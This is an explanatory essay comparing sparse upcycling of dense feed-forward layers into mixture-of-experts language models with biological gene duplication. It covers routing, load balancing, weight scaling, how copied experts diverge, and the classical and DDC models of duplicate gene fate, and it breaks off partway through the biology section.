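# Sparse upcycling and gene duplication: how copied neural network layers become different experts

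## Dense layers, experts and duplicated genes

Sparse upcycling builds a large neural network from a smaller, trained one. It copies some of the small network's layers several times, adds a component that sends each piece of input to only a few of the copies, and trains the result further. The copies start out identical and become different during this training. Gene duplication follows a similar pattern. An accident in a cell duplicates a gene, and the two copies then change separately over many generations. One copy may lose its function, the two may divide the original function between them, or one may gain a new function.

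We can use the measurements to ask whether copied layers behave like duplicated genes, and how they differ from layers that weren't copied from the same original. Both questions require defining some terms first.

### The feed-forward layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a vector of thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of blocks. Each block has two main parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and the feed-forward layer (FFN) then transforms each token's vector separately.

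Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, gives the original form of that layer:

FFN(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁) W₂ + b₂

Here x is the token's vector. The matrix W₁ expands it into a wider hidden vector, the max sets negative entries to zero, and W₂ returns the result to the original width. Training adjusts the layer's weights, which are the numbers in W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂.

Many current models use a gated form instead, in which one projection of x multiplies another. The commonest is SwiGLU:

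FFN(x) = (Swish(xW) ⊗ xV) W₂

Here ⊗ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and Swish(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)) is a smooth function similar to the max above. Shazeer tested the gated forms at an equal parameter count, cutting the hidden width from 3,072 to 2,048 to offset the third matrix. After the full training run, SwiGLU reached a log-perplexity of 1.636 on held-out text, against 1.677 for the plain layer (lower is better). He offered no explanation for the gain. The PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen families of language models all adopted SwiGLU (*Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?*, 2026).

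Each unit of the hidden vector has its own column in W, its own column in V and its own row in W₂, and the layer's output is the sum of the units' contributions. Dividing the units into groups therefore splits the layer into narrower feed-forward layers whose outputs add up to exactly the original output. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026) write out this split for SwiGLU in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, a report on the Allen Institute for AI's training software. Reordering the units also leaves the output unchanged.

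### One token, eight experts

A dense model applies all its parameters to every input, so a wider feed-forward layer makes every token more expensive. A mixture-of-experts model (MoE) avoids this by putting several separate feed-forward layers, the experts, where a block had one. A small learned layer, the router, scores the experts for each token and so determines which of them process it. The output of the whole MoE layer is

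y = Σᵢ gᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x)

where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and gᵢ(x) is its gate weight, the number that multiplies this output before the layer adds everything up. For most experts the gate weight is zero, and the computer skips them.

*Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024) describes Mixtral 8x7B, a model that has eight experts in every block and uses two per token. Suppose a token arrives as a vector x of 4,096 numbers. The router multiplies x by a small matrix to produce eight scores, say 0.2, −0.4, 2.0, 0.1, −1.3, 0.9, 0.5 and −0.7. Top-k routing sends the token to the k experts with the highest scores. With k = 2, those are experts 3 and 6. A softmax, which turns scores into positive numbers that sum to one, converts 2.0 and 0.9 into gate weights of about 0.75 and 0.25. Experts 3 and 6 each process x, and the layer returns 0.75 E₃(x) + 0.25 E₆(x). The next token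 may go to another pair. The next block has its own router and its own eight experts, so its expert 3 has no special connection to expert 3 in this block.

Most of Mixtral's parameters are in its experts. According to the dimensions in the Mixtral paper, each expert has three matrices of 4,096 by 14,336, or about 176 million weights. With eight experts in each of 32 blocks, that comes to 45 billion of the model's 47 billion parameters. A single token uses about 13 billion parameters.

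Designs differ. *Router Upcycling* (2025) gives a formula that applies the softmax to all the scores before the selection and does not rescale the selected weights. With this formula, the gate weights in the example would be about 0.48 and 0.16, so the combined output of the same two experts would be smaller. Some models add a shared expert that processes every token. Others reverse the selection, so that each expert processes the tokens that score highest for it.

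Nothing so far keeps the router from sending most tokens to the same two experts. An expert that receives more tokens early on gets more training, becomes more useful and so receives still more. The usual remedy is a load-balancing loss, an extra training penalty that discourages such crowding. Tao and colleagues give the common version:

L = N Σᵢ fᵢ Pᵢ

In the load-balancing loss L = N Σ fᵢPᵢ, N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of routing choices that go to expert i within a batch of tokens, and Pᵢ is that expert's average router score, with each token's scores summing to one. With eight experts and perfectly even use, L equals 1. If the router splits all the choices and all the score evenly between two of them, L equals 8 × (¼ + ¼) = 4. Training treats the shares fᵢ as fixed and lowers the scores of the crowded experts.

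The penalty is only a proxy for balance, though. If the average scores are even, L equals 1 no matter how unevenly the tokens are distributed. L can even fall below 1 when busy experts are chosen by narrow margins while idle ones receive high scores without being chosen. Tao and colleagues call this token gerrymandering, and in one of their training runs the loss fell while the imbalance grew. The algebra does not depend on that single run, so a low balancing loss does not rule out idle copies. Applying the penalty to each small group of tokens also pushes every group towards using all the experts evenly, which can make the experts less likely to divide the inputs among themselves.

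### Where upcycling is in use

Sparse upcycling builds a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model from a trained dense model, called the dense parent, by copying the parent's feed-forward layers into experts and adding a new router. The experts diverge as the MoE trains further. Komatsuzaki, Lee-Thorp and colleagues introduced the method for language and vision models in *Sparse Upcycling* (2022).

When a model is trained from scratch, each expert starts from its own random weights, so the experts share no trained ancestor.

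Upcycling is appealing because it starts from a dense model that has already been trained. *Marco-MoE* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues at Alibaba, 2026) describes two multilingual language models upcycled from Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a dense model of about 0.6 billion parameters. The larger one has 17.3 billion parameters, with 256 experts per layer, and activates 8 experts and 0.86 billion parameters for each token. *Mamoda2.5* (Mamoda Team at ByteDance, 2026) reports a 25-billion-parameter system for generating and editing images and video, with a generator upcycled from the 5-billion-parameter video model Wan2.2. ByteDance uses the system to edit advertising video. The widely used training library Megatron Core also supports upcycling, as *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) documents.

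In both Marco-MoE and Mamoda2.5, the experts are much narrower than the parent's feed-forward layer, so each expert can receive only part of it, like a partial gene duplicate. For Marco-MoE, the Alibaba group cut the parent's layer into slices, expanded the slices into a larger set of experts and re-randomized part of the weights, which is comparable to damaging a gene as it is copied. In the larger Marco-MoE model, each slice is a quarter of the parent's layer, which would give 64 experts per slice if the slices were copied equally often. For Mamoda2.5, each of 128 experts received its own random sample of 1,024 of the parent's 14,336 hidden units. Each unit was therefore copied into about nine experts on average, and no two experts received the same set.

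Tao and colleagues train from scratch even though their software includes code for upcycling, because they plan long training runs and judge that the advantage of starting from a dense model would not last through them.

### Genes and their copies

A gene is a stretch of DNA from which a cell makes a working product, usually a protein. The coding part determines which protein the cell makes. Regulatory regions are stretches of DNA, usually nearby, where other proteins bind to control which tissues make the product, when, and how much. A gene may have several regulatory regions. If one switches the gene on in the eye and another switches it on in the limb, a mutation in the first can stop the gene from working in the eye without affecting the limb.

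Gene duplications start as accidents. When chromosomes pair up and exchange segments as eggs and sperm form, a misaligned exchange can leave one chromosome with two copies of a gene and its partner with none. Cells sometimes copy a gene's RNA transcript back into DNA and insert that DNA elsewhere in the genome, usually without the gene's original regulatory regions. An error in cell division can also double the entire genome.

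A new duplicate gene first exists in a single individual. Most new duplicates disappear within a few generations because their carriers leave no offspring or happen to pass on the other chromosome. A duplicate that neither helps nor harms its carriers can still spread through the whole population by luck, which geneticists call drift. In an idealized population of N individuals, each with two sets of chromosomes, the chance of this happening is 1 in 2N. The chance is higher if the duplicate is useful and lower if it is harmful.

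Paralogs are genes in one genome that descend from the duplication of a single gene. The genes for the alpha and beta chains of human hemoglobin are an example. Biologists distinguish three classic fates for such a pair:

- Nonfunctionalization: one copy loses its function, and the other carries on alone.
- Subfunctionalization: the copies divide the ancestral gene's functions between them.
- Neofunctionalization: one copy gains a function that the ancestral gene lacked.

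### Being different and being specialized

Expert diversity and expert specialization are easy to confuse. Diversity is how much experts differ in their weights or outputs. Specialization is how much they handle different inputs, and how much the model needs each expert for the inputs that expert handles.

Specialization requires the router to send different kinds of input to different experts, and the experts to process them differently enough that removing one hurts the model on the inputs that expert receives. Differences in weights or outputs are not enough. If the hidden units of one of two identical experts are shuffled, the weight matrices look unrelated when compared entry by entry, but the experts still compute the same function. Adding random noise to the weights makes the outputs differ too, but doesn't make either expert better at anything. Separating the inputs is also not enough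 on its own. If a router sent nouns to one expert and verbs to its exact copy, swapping the two experts would change nothing.

Experts may also divide the work in ways that a person would not. Jiang and colleagues looked in Mixtral for experts that specialized in subjects such as biology or philosophy, and found that tokens were spread across the experts in nearly the same way for biology abstracts, philosophy papers and arXiv preprints written in LaTeX. The routing was more closely related to surface features of the text. The word "self" in Python code often went to the same expert, and so did indentation. In one of the middle blocks, consecutive tokens had the same first-choice expert about a quarter of the time, twice the 12.5% expected by chance. These counts of where tokens went don't measure how much worse Mixtral would perform without a given expert.

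Work on upcycling tends to treat diversity among experts as a way to make them specialize. In the Marco-MoE report, Jiang and colleagues argue that experts with identical starting weights struggle to specialize, so they re-randomize part of each expert. *SPRI* (2026), which proposes another way of setting the starting weights, likewise describes added noise and partial re-randomization as ways to make experts less homogeneous. The idea is plausible, but an experiment that measures only how far apart the weights are does not test whether diversity leads to specialization.

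### What would count as an answer

In an MoE, an expert that the router never selects, or that one can delete without harm, would correspond to a gene copy that has lost its function. If two experts divided the work of the parent's layer, and the model needed each for its share, that would look like subfunctionalization. An expert with a useful ability that the dense parent lacked would be a possible case of neofunctionalization.

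Experts trained from scratch can also fall idle or divide the inputs among themselves, although they have no common ancestor. Either pattern among copied experts is therefore weak evidence for an effect of shared descent until researchers have checked for it in a from-scratch model of the same design.

There is reason to expect upcycled experts to differ from experts trained from scratch. Komatsuzaki and colleagues found that from-scratch MoEs improved faster per training step than upcycled ones, and attributed this partly to experts being able to diversify independently from the start. But they also cited a larger learning rate, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of shared ancestry. Tao and colleagues note that copied experts all start as the same function, so any specialization must come from the router and further training. They give this as a reason for a design choice but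 do not measure it themselves. If common descent has a lasting effect, upcycled and from-scratch models should differ after comparable training in how similar their experts are, or in how easily one expert can replace another.

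## How a dense layer is copied and why the copies start to differ

Eight exact copies of a layer can't compute anything that the layer alone couldn't. An upcycled model benefits from the weights in its extra experts only as the copies diverge, and any lasting trace of their common origin has to survive that divergence. It therefore matters what the copying leaves unchanged and what first makes the copies differ.

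### Copying the checkpoint

Komatsuzaki and colleagues start from a checkpoint, the saved weights of a trained dense model. Their language experiments use T5, a transformer with one stack of blocks for reading text (the encoder) and another for writing it (the decoder). Their vision experiments use Vision Transformers, which treat patches of an image as tokens. The upcycled model keeps the parent's number of blocks and their shape. Building it takes five steps:

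1. Choose the feed-forward layers to replace. The default is half of them, which for T5 means every other layer, starting with the second.
2. Put 32 experts in place of each chosen layer, every one an exact copy of it.
3. Copy everything else unchanged: the attention layers, the normalization layers, the embeddings, the output layer and the remaining feed-forward layers.
4. Give each new MoE layer a router with small random weights, drawn for T5 from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.02.
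5. Resume training with the parent's batch size, weight decay and learning-rate schedule. (The learning rate sets the size of each training step, and weight decay is a steady pull of all weights towards zero.)

The optimizer, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes, keeps running statistics of past gradients and uses them to scale each step. Komatsuzaki and colleagues tried giving every expert the parent's statistics as well as its weights. This improved the vision models regardless of the number of experts, but not the language models, so the group used it only for vision. There are no statistics to copy for the router, because the parent had no router.

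Several of the defaults are compromises. In a vision model with 12 blocks, replacing the last five or six feed-forward layers gave the best balance between quality and compute, and replacing the first one tended to cause problems. Increasing the number of experts, from 2 up to 128, generally gave a better model for the same training time, but also a larger drop in quality immediately after the copying.

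Copying the parent's weights into the experts helps. A model that kept the rest of the parent but started its experts from random weights needed a long time to catch up with the copied version. Copying the parent into some of the experts and randomizing the others also did worse than copying it into all of them. After about 60% extra training, the dense parent, T5 Base, scored 77.1 on SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, compared with 77.2 before. The upcycled version reached 79.2 with about the same extra training time.

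### Counting the parameters

Liew, Kato and Takase (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, replace every feed-forward layer, which makes the arithmetic simple. Let d be the hidden size, the length of a token's vector. Attention has four matrices of d by d, so it holds 4d² weights per block. The feed-forward layer is a SwiGLU layer with a hidden vector four times as wide, so its three matrices of d by 4d hold 12d². With n experts, of which each token uses k, a block stores (4 + 12n)d² weights and applies (4 + 12k)d² of them to a token. For eight experts and top-2 routing:

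| Weights per block, in units of d² | Attention | Feed-forward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense parent | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| Upcycled model, active for one token | 4 | 24 | 28 |
| Upcycled model, stored | 4 | 96 | 100 |

The formulas leave out small terms such as the router's 8d weights, but they fit the real models closely. The largest parent that Liew and colleagues trained has 1.09 billion non-embedding parameters, and its upcycled version has 6.79 billion, a ratio of 6.25, or 100/16.

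At the start, 84 of those 100 units are repeats, because they hold seven extra copies of a 12-unit layer. The upcycled model takes up more than six times the parent's memory but, apart from the router, contains no information that the parent lacked.

It also does 28/16 = 1.75 times the parent's work per token, so part of its later advantage may come from extra computation and not from having more distinct weights. He, Khattar and colleagues (2024), in *Upcycling Large Language Models into Mixture of Experts*, give some idea of the size of each effect. They compared versions of NVIDIA's 15-billion-parameter Nemotron-4 after another trillion tokens of training. The dense version reached 65.3% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. An upcycled version with 64 narrow experts, which costs about the same per token as the dense one, reached 66.2%. A version with eight full-width experts and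 top-2 routing reached 67.6%. (The two upcycled versions also differed in batch size, so this is not a clean separation.)

### When the output stays the same

Function preservation is the property that a model computes the same outputs just after the copying as its dense parent did. Call the parent's feed-forward layer F. Straight after the copying, every expert computes F, and the MoE layer returns

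y = Σᵢ gᵢ(x) F(x) = (Σᵢ gᵢ(x)) F(x)

Only the sum of the gate weights matters, not which experts the router selects or how it divides the weight among them.

In the earlier Mixtral example, the softmax comes after the selection, so the two experts' gate weights of 0.75 and 0.25 sum to 1 and the layer returns exactly F(x). Liew and colleagues also apply the softmax after the selection, so their models keep the parent's output whatever the random router does.

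If the router applies the softmax to all eight scores before selecting the top two experts, the two weights sum to only 0.64, so the layer returns 0.64 F(x). The output shrinks further as the scores become more even. A router with near-zero parameters gives each expert a weight of about 1/8, so the layer returns about a quarter of F(x). A quarter is the minimum, because the two largest of eight weights can't sum to less than 2/8.

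A transformer block adds the feed-forward output to the token's vector. The shrinkage therefore removes up to three quarters of that output and doesn't change the vector it is added to. But the shrinkage happens in every upcycled layer, and each layer's error carries into the next.

Another problem arises in Komatsuzaki and colleagues' vision models and T5 encoder, where the experts select the tokens, so some tokens reach several experts and others reach none. If three experts select a token with weights 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, dividing each weight by the sum gives 0.5, 0.33 and 0.17, and the output is again exactly F(x). But if no expert selects a token, the layer contributes nothing to it. If 32 experts chose independently and each took 1/32 of the tokens, about 36% of tokens would go without any expert. If each expert took twice as many, about 13% would. This is only a rough model of the selection,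 but it fits the group's observation that letting experts take more tokens reduces the initial drop.

Exactly preserving the parent's output matters less than one might expect once training resumes. Normalizing the gate weights helped Komatsuzaki et al.'s vision models but not their language models, which scored 78.8 on SuperGLUE with normalization and 79.3 without. He et al. consistently got better results by applying the softmax to all experts before choosing among them, even though the new model then no longer matches its parent at the start. They guess that normalizing over only the chosen experts throws away information in the absolute size of the router's scores.

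Even when the copied model starts out computing exactly the same function as the dense model, its loss can rise at first. This happened in Liew and colleagues' experiments because their best schedule raises the learning rate again after the copying. The rise was temporary, and keeping the learning rate low throughout gave a worse model.

### Repairing the scale

The mismatch is worse with narrow experts. To make 64 of them, He and colleagues cut the parent's feed-forward layer into eight slices and copied each slice eight times. They sent each token to eight experts. With no further adjustment, the loss was very high and did not come back down to the parent's level, a problem they traced to two faults.

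One problem is the scale of the output. The parent layer adds the outputs of its eight slices at full strength. An MoE layer whose gate weights sum to 1 takes a weighted average of them instead, so its output is about eight times too small. If the softmax is over all 64 experts, each gate weight is about 1/64 and the output is about 64 times too small.

The other fault is that the eight selected experts may not include exactly one copy of each slice, which is necessary to reproduce the parent. If a token's eight experts were drawn at random from the 64, they would include one copy of each slice about once in 260 draws. Usually some slices would be present twice and others missing.

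Virtual group initialization repeats router weights so that the router selects one copy of each slice. Suppose the layer has two slices, A and B, with two copies of each: A₁, B₁, A₂ and B₂. A₁ and B₁ share one set of random router weights, and A₂ and B₂ share another, so the experts in each pair always have equal scores. In He and colleagues' example, the router gives the four experts shares of 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2 for a token. Top-2 routing selects A₁ and B₁, and the layer returns 0.3(A + B), which keeps the slices in the right proportions but is only 0.3 times the parent's output.

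Weight scaling then corrects the size. Let there be R copies of each of G slices, and let each token use k experts, with an equal number of copies of every slice among them. If the router is near uniform, each gate weight is about 1/(RG), the selected experts add up to k/G times the parent's output, and the layer returns

y ≈ k / (R G²) · F(x)

For R = G = k = 8, the output is F(x)/64. The Nemotron-4 layer has two matrices with a squaring step between them, so multiplying both matrices by c multiplies the hidden vector by c² and the output by c³. To restore F(x), c must be the cube root of RG²/k. In this example RG²/k is 64, so c is 4. For eight full-width copies with top-2 routing, RG²/k is 4, so c is about 1.59.

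The formula is not exact for SwiGLU layers, because the Swish function's output does not scale in proportion to its input, but it still worked in practice. For a 2-billion-parameter SwiGLU model with 64 experts, He and colleagues tried c = 2, 2.5 and 4, and 4 worked best. For Nemotron-4 with eight full-width experts and top-1 routing, weight scaling improved the training loss by 1.5%.

There is something odd about the alternatives they tried. Multiplying the layer's output by a constant would also restore the scale at the start, but it did not work well, and neither did a multiplier that training could adjust. Scaling only the last matrix was worse than scaling both. All of these can give about the same output before the first training step, so the difference has to come from the training that follows. (Larger weights and a larger multiplier can produce the same output and yet respond differently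 to the same size of weight change.)

The long-run benefit of weight scaling is also uncertain. In the Marco-MoE report, Jiang and colleagues multiply the weights by the cube root of the number of slices. In a 100-billion-token test, this reduced sudden spikes in the loss, but the final loss was similar with and without it. Megatron Core now offers both weight scaling and virtual groups, according to *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core*.

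### Copy number and gene dosage

Gene dosage is the number of copies of a gene in a cell, which affects how much of the gene's product the cell makes. A second copy often means roughly twice as much product, unless the cell's regulation compensates. With normalized gate weights, eight copies of a dense layer together produce the same output as the original. With a softmax over all experts, adding copies reduces the output, because each expert gets a smaller share of the weight and each token still uses only two experts. Engineers can scale up the weights to compensate for this reduction, whereas the usual problem with a duplicated gene is too much product.

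Virtual groups fit the comparison with genes better because the slices of a feed-forward layer, like many proteins, have to be combined in fixed proportions. Hemoglobin needs equal numbers of alpha and beta chains. In beta thalassemia, the body makes too few beta chains, and the surplus alpha chains clump together and damage red blood cells. A feed-forward layer needs one of each slice. Two copies of slice A and none of slice B give the wrong output, and scaling that output doesn't correct it.

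Duplicating a whole genome keeps the proportions between genes, and He and colleagues likewise make the same number of copies of every slice. This can be enough in a cell, because all the copies can be active together. But each token in an MoE uses only a few experts, so equal copy numbers don't ensure that the proportions are right within every selection, as they have to be. The comparison with dosage describes the two faults fairly, but it adds no predictions to what multiplying out the formula already gives.

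### What each copy learns from

Once its output is restored, the upcycled model computes the same function as the dense parent but has more parameters. The copies start to differ because they train on different tokens.

Training changes a weight in proportion to its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with that weight. Let δ(x) be the gradient of the loss with respect to the MoE layer's output for token x. By the chain rule, expert j receives gⱼ(x)δ(x), the same signal multiplied by its own gate weight. (*Beyond Student* (2026) derives the same step for another network with several gated branches.) Adding up over the tokens in a batch gives the gradient for the expert's weights θⱼ:

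∂L/∂θⱼ = Σₓ gⱼ(x) Jⱼ(x)ᵀ δ(x)

Jⱼ(x) describes how expert j's output for x changes with its weights. The gate weight is zero for every token not sent to expert j, so the sum covers only the tokens it receives.

At the first step, all the experts have the same weights, so Jⱼ is the same for all of them. If each token's gate weights sum to 1, the experts' gradients add up to the gradient that the parent would have received from the same batch. The router determines each expert's share of that gradient, and the shares are unequal.

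A toy case shows why this can help. Suppose the parent has a single weight w = 2 and outputs w·x. Tokens A and B both have x = 1 but differ in another feature that affects only the router. The correct outputs are 3 for A and 1 for B, and the loss is half the squared error. The parent outputs 2 for both, so its errors of −1 and +1 cancel and w stays at 2.

Now suppose the layer is copied into two experts, and the random router happens to give expert 1 a gate weight of 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B, with the remainder going to expert 2. The output is still 2 for both tokens. But the gradients from A and B, which cancelled in the parent, no longer cancel in either copy. Expert 1 has a gradient of 0.75 × (−1) + 0.25 × 1 = −0.5, and expert 2 has +0.5. A step with learning rate 0.1 moves their weights in opposite directions, to 2.05 and 1.95. The outputs become 2.025 for A and 1.975 for B, both closer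 to the correct values.

If the router had given both experts a gate weight of 0.5 for both tokens, nothing would have moved. The general case is no better. Suppose every expert is active for every token, with equal gate weights. All the copies then have the same gradient, and if they also have the same optimizer statistics they take the same step and are still identical afterwards. The balancing loss can't separate them, since their use is already perfectly even. By repetition they stay identical for ever, however long the training and however varied the data, because every batch reaches all of them alike. (A source of randomness that treated the experts differently, such as switching off random hidden units in each one separately, would break the tie.)

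Top-k routing with a randomly initialized router avoids this problem from the first step because it sends different tokens to different experts. With eight experts and top-2 routing, each expert receives a quarter of the tokens on average, and no two experts receive the same set unless by coincidence. Because a router score is a weighted sum of the entries of x, tokens with similar vectors tend to go to the same experts, batch after batch. If the router instead assigned each token at random, every expert would see the same mixture of tokens in the long run, and their gradients would differ only through sampling noise.

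Jiang and colleagues overstate the problem when they write in the Marco-MoE report that identical copies have "no initial gradient variance between experts". That would be true if the copies received the same tokens with the same gate weights. The gradient differences may still be too small or too poorly chosen to lead to good specialization, but that has to be measured.

The learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps, also affects how far the copies move from the parent. He and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each expert's weights and the parent's, averaged over experts and layers, where 1 means the two sets of weights point in the same direction. When they trained at the low rate used at the end of the parent's training, the similarity stayed close to 1. When they raised the rate back to 1e-4 or 2e-4, near or at the parent's original peak, the similarity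 fell to between 0.6 and 0.7, and the model eventually reached a lower loss. This measures how far the experts moved from the parent, not from each other, but He and colleagues also report that experts trained at the low rate stayed very similar to each other.

### Why the router starts later than the experts

The experts get a useful gradient at once. The router, with normalized gate weights, does not. Raising the score sⱼ of a selected expert increases its gate weight and reduces the others in proportion, so the layer's output moves from the current mixture y towards that expert's own output:

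∂y/∂sⱼ = gⱼ (Eⱼ − y)

While all the experts are identical, Eⱼ equals y, so this is zero. Even a token with a large error gives the router no information, because choosing a different expert would not have changed the result. The scores of unselected experts also have no effect on y unless they rise enough to change the selection, and the gradient does not capture that jump.

At the first step, then, only the balancing loss gives the router a gradient. This gradient depends on how crowded each expert is, and carries no information about which tokens would benefit from going together. (Weight decay also acts on the router, but it shrinks all the weights by the same factor and leaves the ranking of the scores unchanged.)

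Some recent MoEs have no balancing loss. *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026) describes a design in which each expert has a bias that affects its selection but not its gate weight. After every step, an update rule raises the bias of underused experts by a fixed amount and lowers the bias of overused ones. If someone upcycled a dense model into this design with normalized gate weights, the router would initially receive no gradient, but the biases would still redistribute the tokens and the experts would still diverge.

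The router soon gets a useful training signal. In the toy case, after one step the experts output 2.05 and 1.95 for token A, and the mixture is 2.025. Expert 1 is now slightly closer to the correct answer of 3. The gradient for its score on A is 0.75 × (2.05 − 2.025) × (−0.975), or about −0.018, so the next step raises that score. Expert 1 then has a larger share of A, trains more on A and moves closer to the correct answer. The same thing happens for token B in favour of expert 2, so training reinforces the router's initial preferences, even though they were accidental.

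In *Soft-to-Hard Routing in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Rastegar (2026) finds this kind of feedback in a simplified model with two experts, a nearly balanced router and normally distributed inputs. Once the experts differ slightly, a small tilt in the router grows along the direction that the true rule behind the data uses to separate inputs. The calculation assumes a very simple task and a router that mixes the outputs of both experts, so it makes the mechanism plausible but doesn't show that it occurs in large models.

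If the router selects one expert and then normalizes its gate weight, that weight is always exactly 1. The router therefore gets no gradient from the task loss, even after the experts have become different. This is why He and colleagues restrict this order of operations to cases where k, the number of experts selected per token, is greater than 1.

If the softmax is applied to all the experts before any are selected, the task gradient is not zero at the start. For eight identical experts and a near-uniform router, raising a selected expert's score changes the output by about 0.09 F(x) per unit, and raising an unselected expert's score changes it by about −0.03 F(x) per unit. These changes scale the layer's output without altering its direction, so the router can learn early how strongly the layer should act on a token, but not which expert suits it. If the loss is higher because the output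 has shrunk, training will raise the scores of whichever experts the random router had already selected, reinforcing an arbitrary choice.

Without the balancing loss, He and colleagues ended up with dead experts, which receive hardly any tokens, and the training loss stopped improving early. When the balancing coefficient was too large, the penalty outweighed the language modeling objective. Coefficients between 0.001 and 0.01 worked best for them, and Liew and colleagues settled on 0.001.

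The way the router's initial weights are randomly drawn seems to matter little. *Drop-Upcycling* (2025) compares five ways of drawing them in a model with eight exact copies, training each version on 50 billion tokens. A standard deviation of 0.02 had the best average score, although preliminary runs had favoured 0.28. The paper concludes that almost any choice will probably work if the weights are not extreme.

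### Noise and mutation

If the trouble with copies is that they start out the same, an obvious remedy is to make them slightly different by hand. Komatsuzaki and colleagues added independent Gaussian noise to each expert's weights. Small amounts had little or no effect, and large amounts made the model worse. Noise in the router's weights did not help either. Liew and colleagues saw no advantage from noise or from partly altering the copied weights in preliminary runs. (More deliberate schemes re-randomize chosen parts of each expert, with reported gains in some cases.)

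The algebra suggests why small noise has so little effect. Routing already breaks the symmetry at the first step without it. Noise does make Eⱼ − y nonzero, which gives the router a task gradient immediately, but any expert that then does slightly better on a token does so by chance, and the first few real updates may well outweigh that advantage. Large noise differs mainly in that it also destroys what the parent had learned.

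Noise added to the weights is the closest equivalent of mutation in upcycling. Mutations arise whether or not they are useful, and a change of any size is more likely to damage a working gene than to improve it. In a population, selection can keep the rare improvements and discard the rest. Upcycling has only one model and no selection, so harmful noise stays in the weights until training corrects it.

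Ordinary training updates separate the copies. For every weight in an active expert, the gradient gives the direction of change that would reduce the loss on the current batch, and all the weights change together. Genetic mutation has no comparable signal for which letters of a gene to change. Upcycling also involves chance, in the router's random initial weights and the order of the training data, and this largely determines *which* copy gets which tokens. Swapping two rows of the initial router would swap how the two experts develop. But the gradient determines how each copy changes in response to the tokens it gets.

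Duplicated genes and copied experts differ most clearly when a copy goes unused. An unused gene keeps collecting mutations, and eventually one of them disables it. An expert that the router never selects gets no gradient, so it remains a working copy of the parent's layer, though weight decay may slowly shrink its weights.

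## What happens to duplicated genes

Mutations eventually disable one copy of most duplicated genes. Yet genomes contain many pairs of working paralogs, some hundreds of millions of years old. Biologists have proposed several explanations for why both copies survive in these cases. In some, natural selection improves the copies, but one of the most influential explanations doesn't require any improvement.

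### Ohno's spare copy

Susumu Ohno gave the classical account in his book *Evolution by Gene Duplication* (1970). Selection preserves an essential gene because carriers of a mutation that damages it leave fewer offspring. Once the gene is duplicated, one copy can maintain the old function while the other accumulates "formerly forbidden mutations", a phrase that Mihajlovic, Iyengar and colleagues (2025) quote from the book in *A direct experimental test of Ohno's hypothesis*. In rare cases these mutations give the copy a new function, which is called neofunctionalization, and selection then preserves both copies.

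The spare copy is also free to deteriorate, and far more mutations damage a gene than improve it. A null mutation leaves a gene without any working product. Suppose null mutations arise at a rate u per gene copy per generation, and one working copy is enough for the organism. In a population of N individuals, each with two sets of chromosomes, about 2Nu new null mutations arise in each duplicate every generation. They do no harm while the other duplicate works, so each has the usual 1 in 2N chance of spreading by drift. The population size cancels, and null mutations take over each duplicate at rate u. With two duplicates exposed, the chance that one of them has failed after t generations is about

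P = 1 − e^(−2ut)

Force, Lynch and colleagues (1999) cite this result in *Preservation of Duplicate Genes by Complementary, Degenerative Mutations*. If u is one in a million, the chance is 86% after a million generations. A useful new function would have to appear and spread before the copy decays, a problem geneticists call Ohno's dilemma.

Lynch and Conery (2000), in *The Evolutionary Fate and Consequences of Duplicate Genes*, used the genomes of several eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus) to estimate how often genes duplicate and how long the duplicates last. New duplicates arise at an average rate of about 0.01 per gene per million years, so a genome of 20,000 genes would gain about 200 every million years. The vast majority are silenced within a few million years. For animals, the BioNumbers entry *Average time before silencing of one duplicate gene pair member in animals*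 gives a mean of about 4 million years, taken from a later article by Lynch.

Lynch and Conery also found that selection on most duplicates relaxes briefly early in their history. The few survivors then come under strong purifying selection, which removes most new changes to a gene. Both surviving copies therefore matter to the organism, but this finding doesn't explain how the second became important.

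### More survivors than expected

Force and colleagues noticed that more duplicates survive than the classical account can explain. Their evidence came from species whose ancestors had doubled their entire genome. Some fish lineages have kept both copies of 30% to 75% of their protein-coding genes for 50 to 100 million years. The frog *Xenopus laevis* has kept about half for 30 million years, and maize has kept 72% for 11 million. Maize has one generation a year, so with u at one in a million, the formula above would leave fewer than one pair in a billion intact.

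A high rate of neofunctionalization could explain this, but Force and colleagues knew of no convincing evidence that most of the retained copies had gained new functions. Very large populations could also slow the losses, because selection would then act against individuals with no working copy of either duplicate, but the group thought the populations might need to be unrealistically large. Gene dosage could also explain the retention, since an organism with a doubled genome may need to keep its gene products in proportion. However, most of the retained genes had lost a copy in some related species with a doubled genome, which is evidence against a strict dosage requirement, at least for the enzymes in question.

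Their own explanation starts from the fact that many genes have several regulatory regions, which can fail separately. In the fruit fly gene *cut*, for example, mutations in the long stretch of DNA that controls it fall into five groups, each with its own effects on tissues such as the wings, the legs and the nervous system. A duplicate can therefore lose part of its function and keep the rest, whereas the classical account treats a gene as having a single function that a copy either keeps or loses.

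### Two regulatory regions

Force and colleagues proposed the duplication-degeneration-complementation (DDC) model to explain how such partial losses can preserve both copies. For example, a gene might have one regulatory region for the eye and another for the limb. Null mutations occur in each regulatory region at rate r and in the coding region at rate c. The animal needs at least one working copy of the gene in each place.

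The first null mutation to spread can occur in either copy. With probability c/(2r + c), it hits a coding region and disables that copy. With probability 2r/(2r + c), it hits a regulatory region, so that copy A, for example, loses its eye region.

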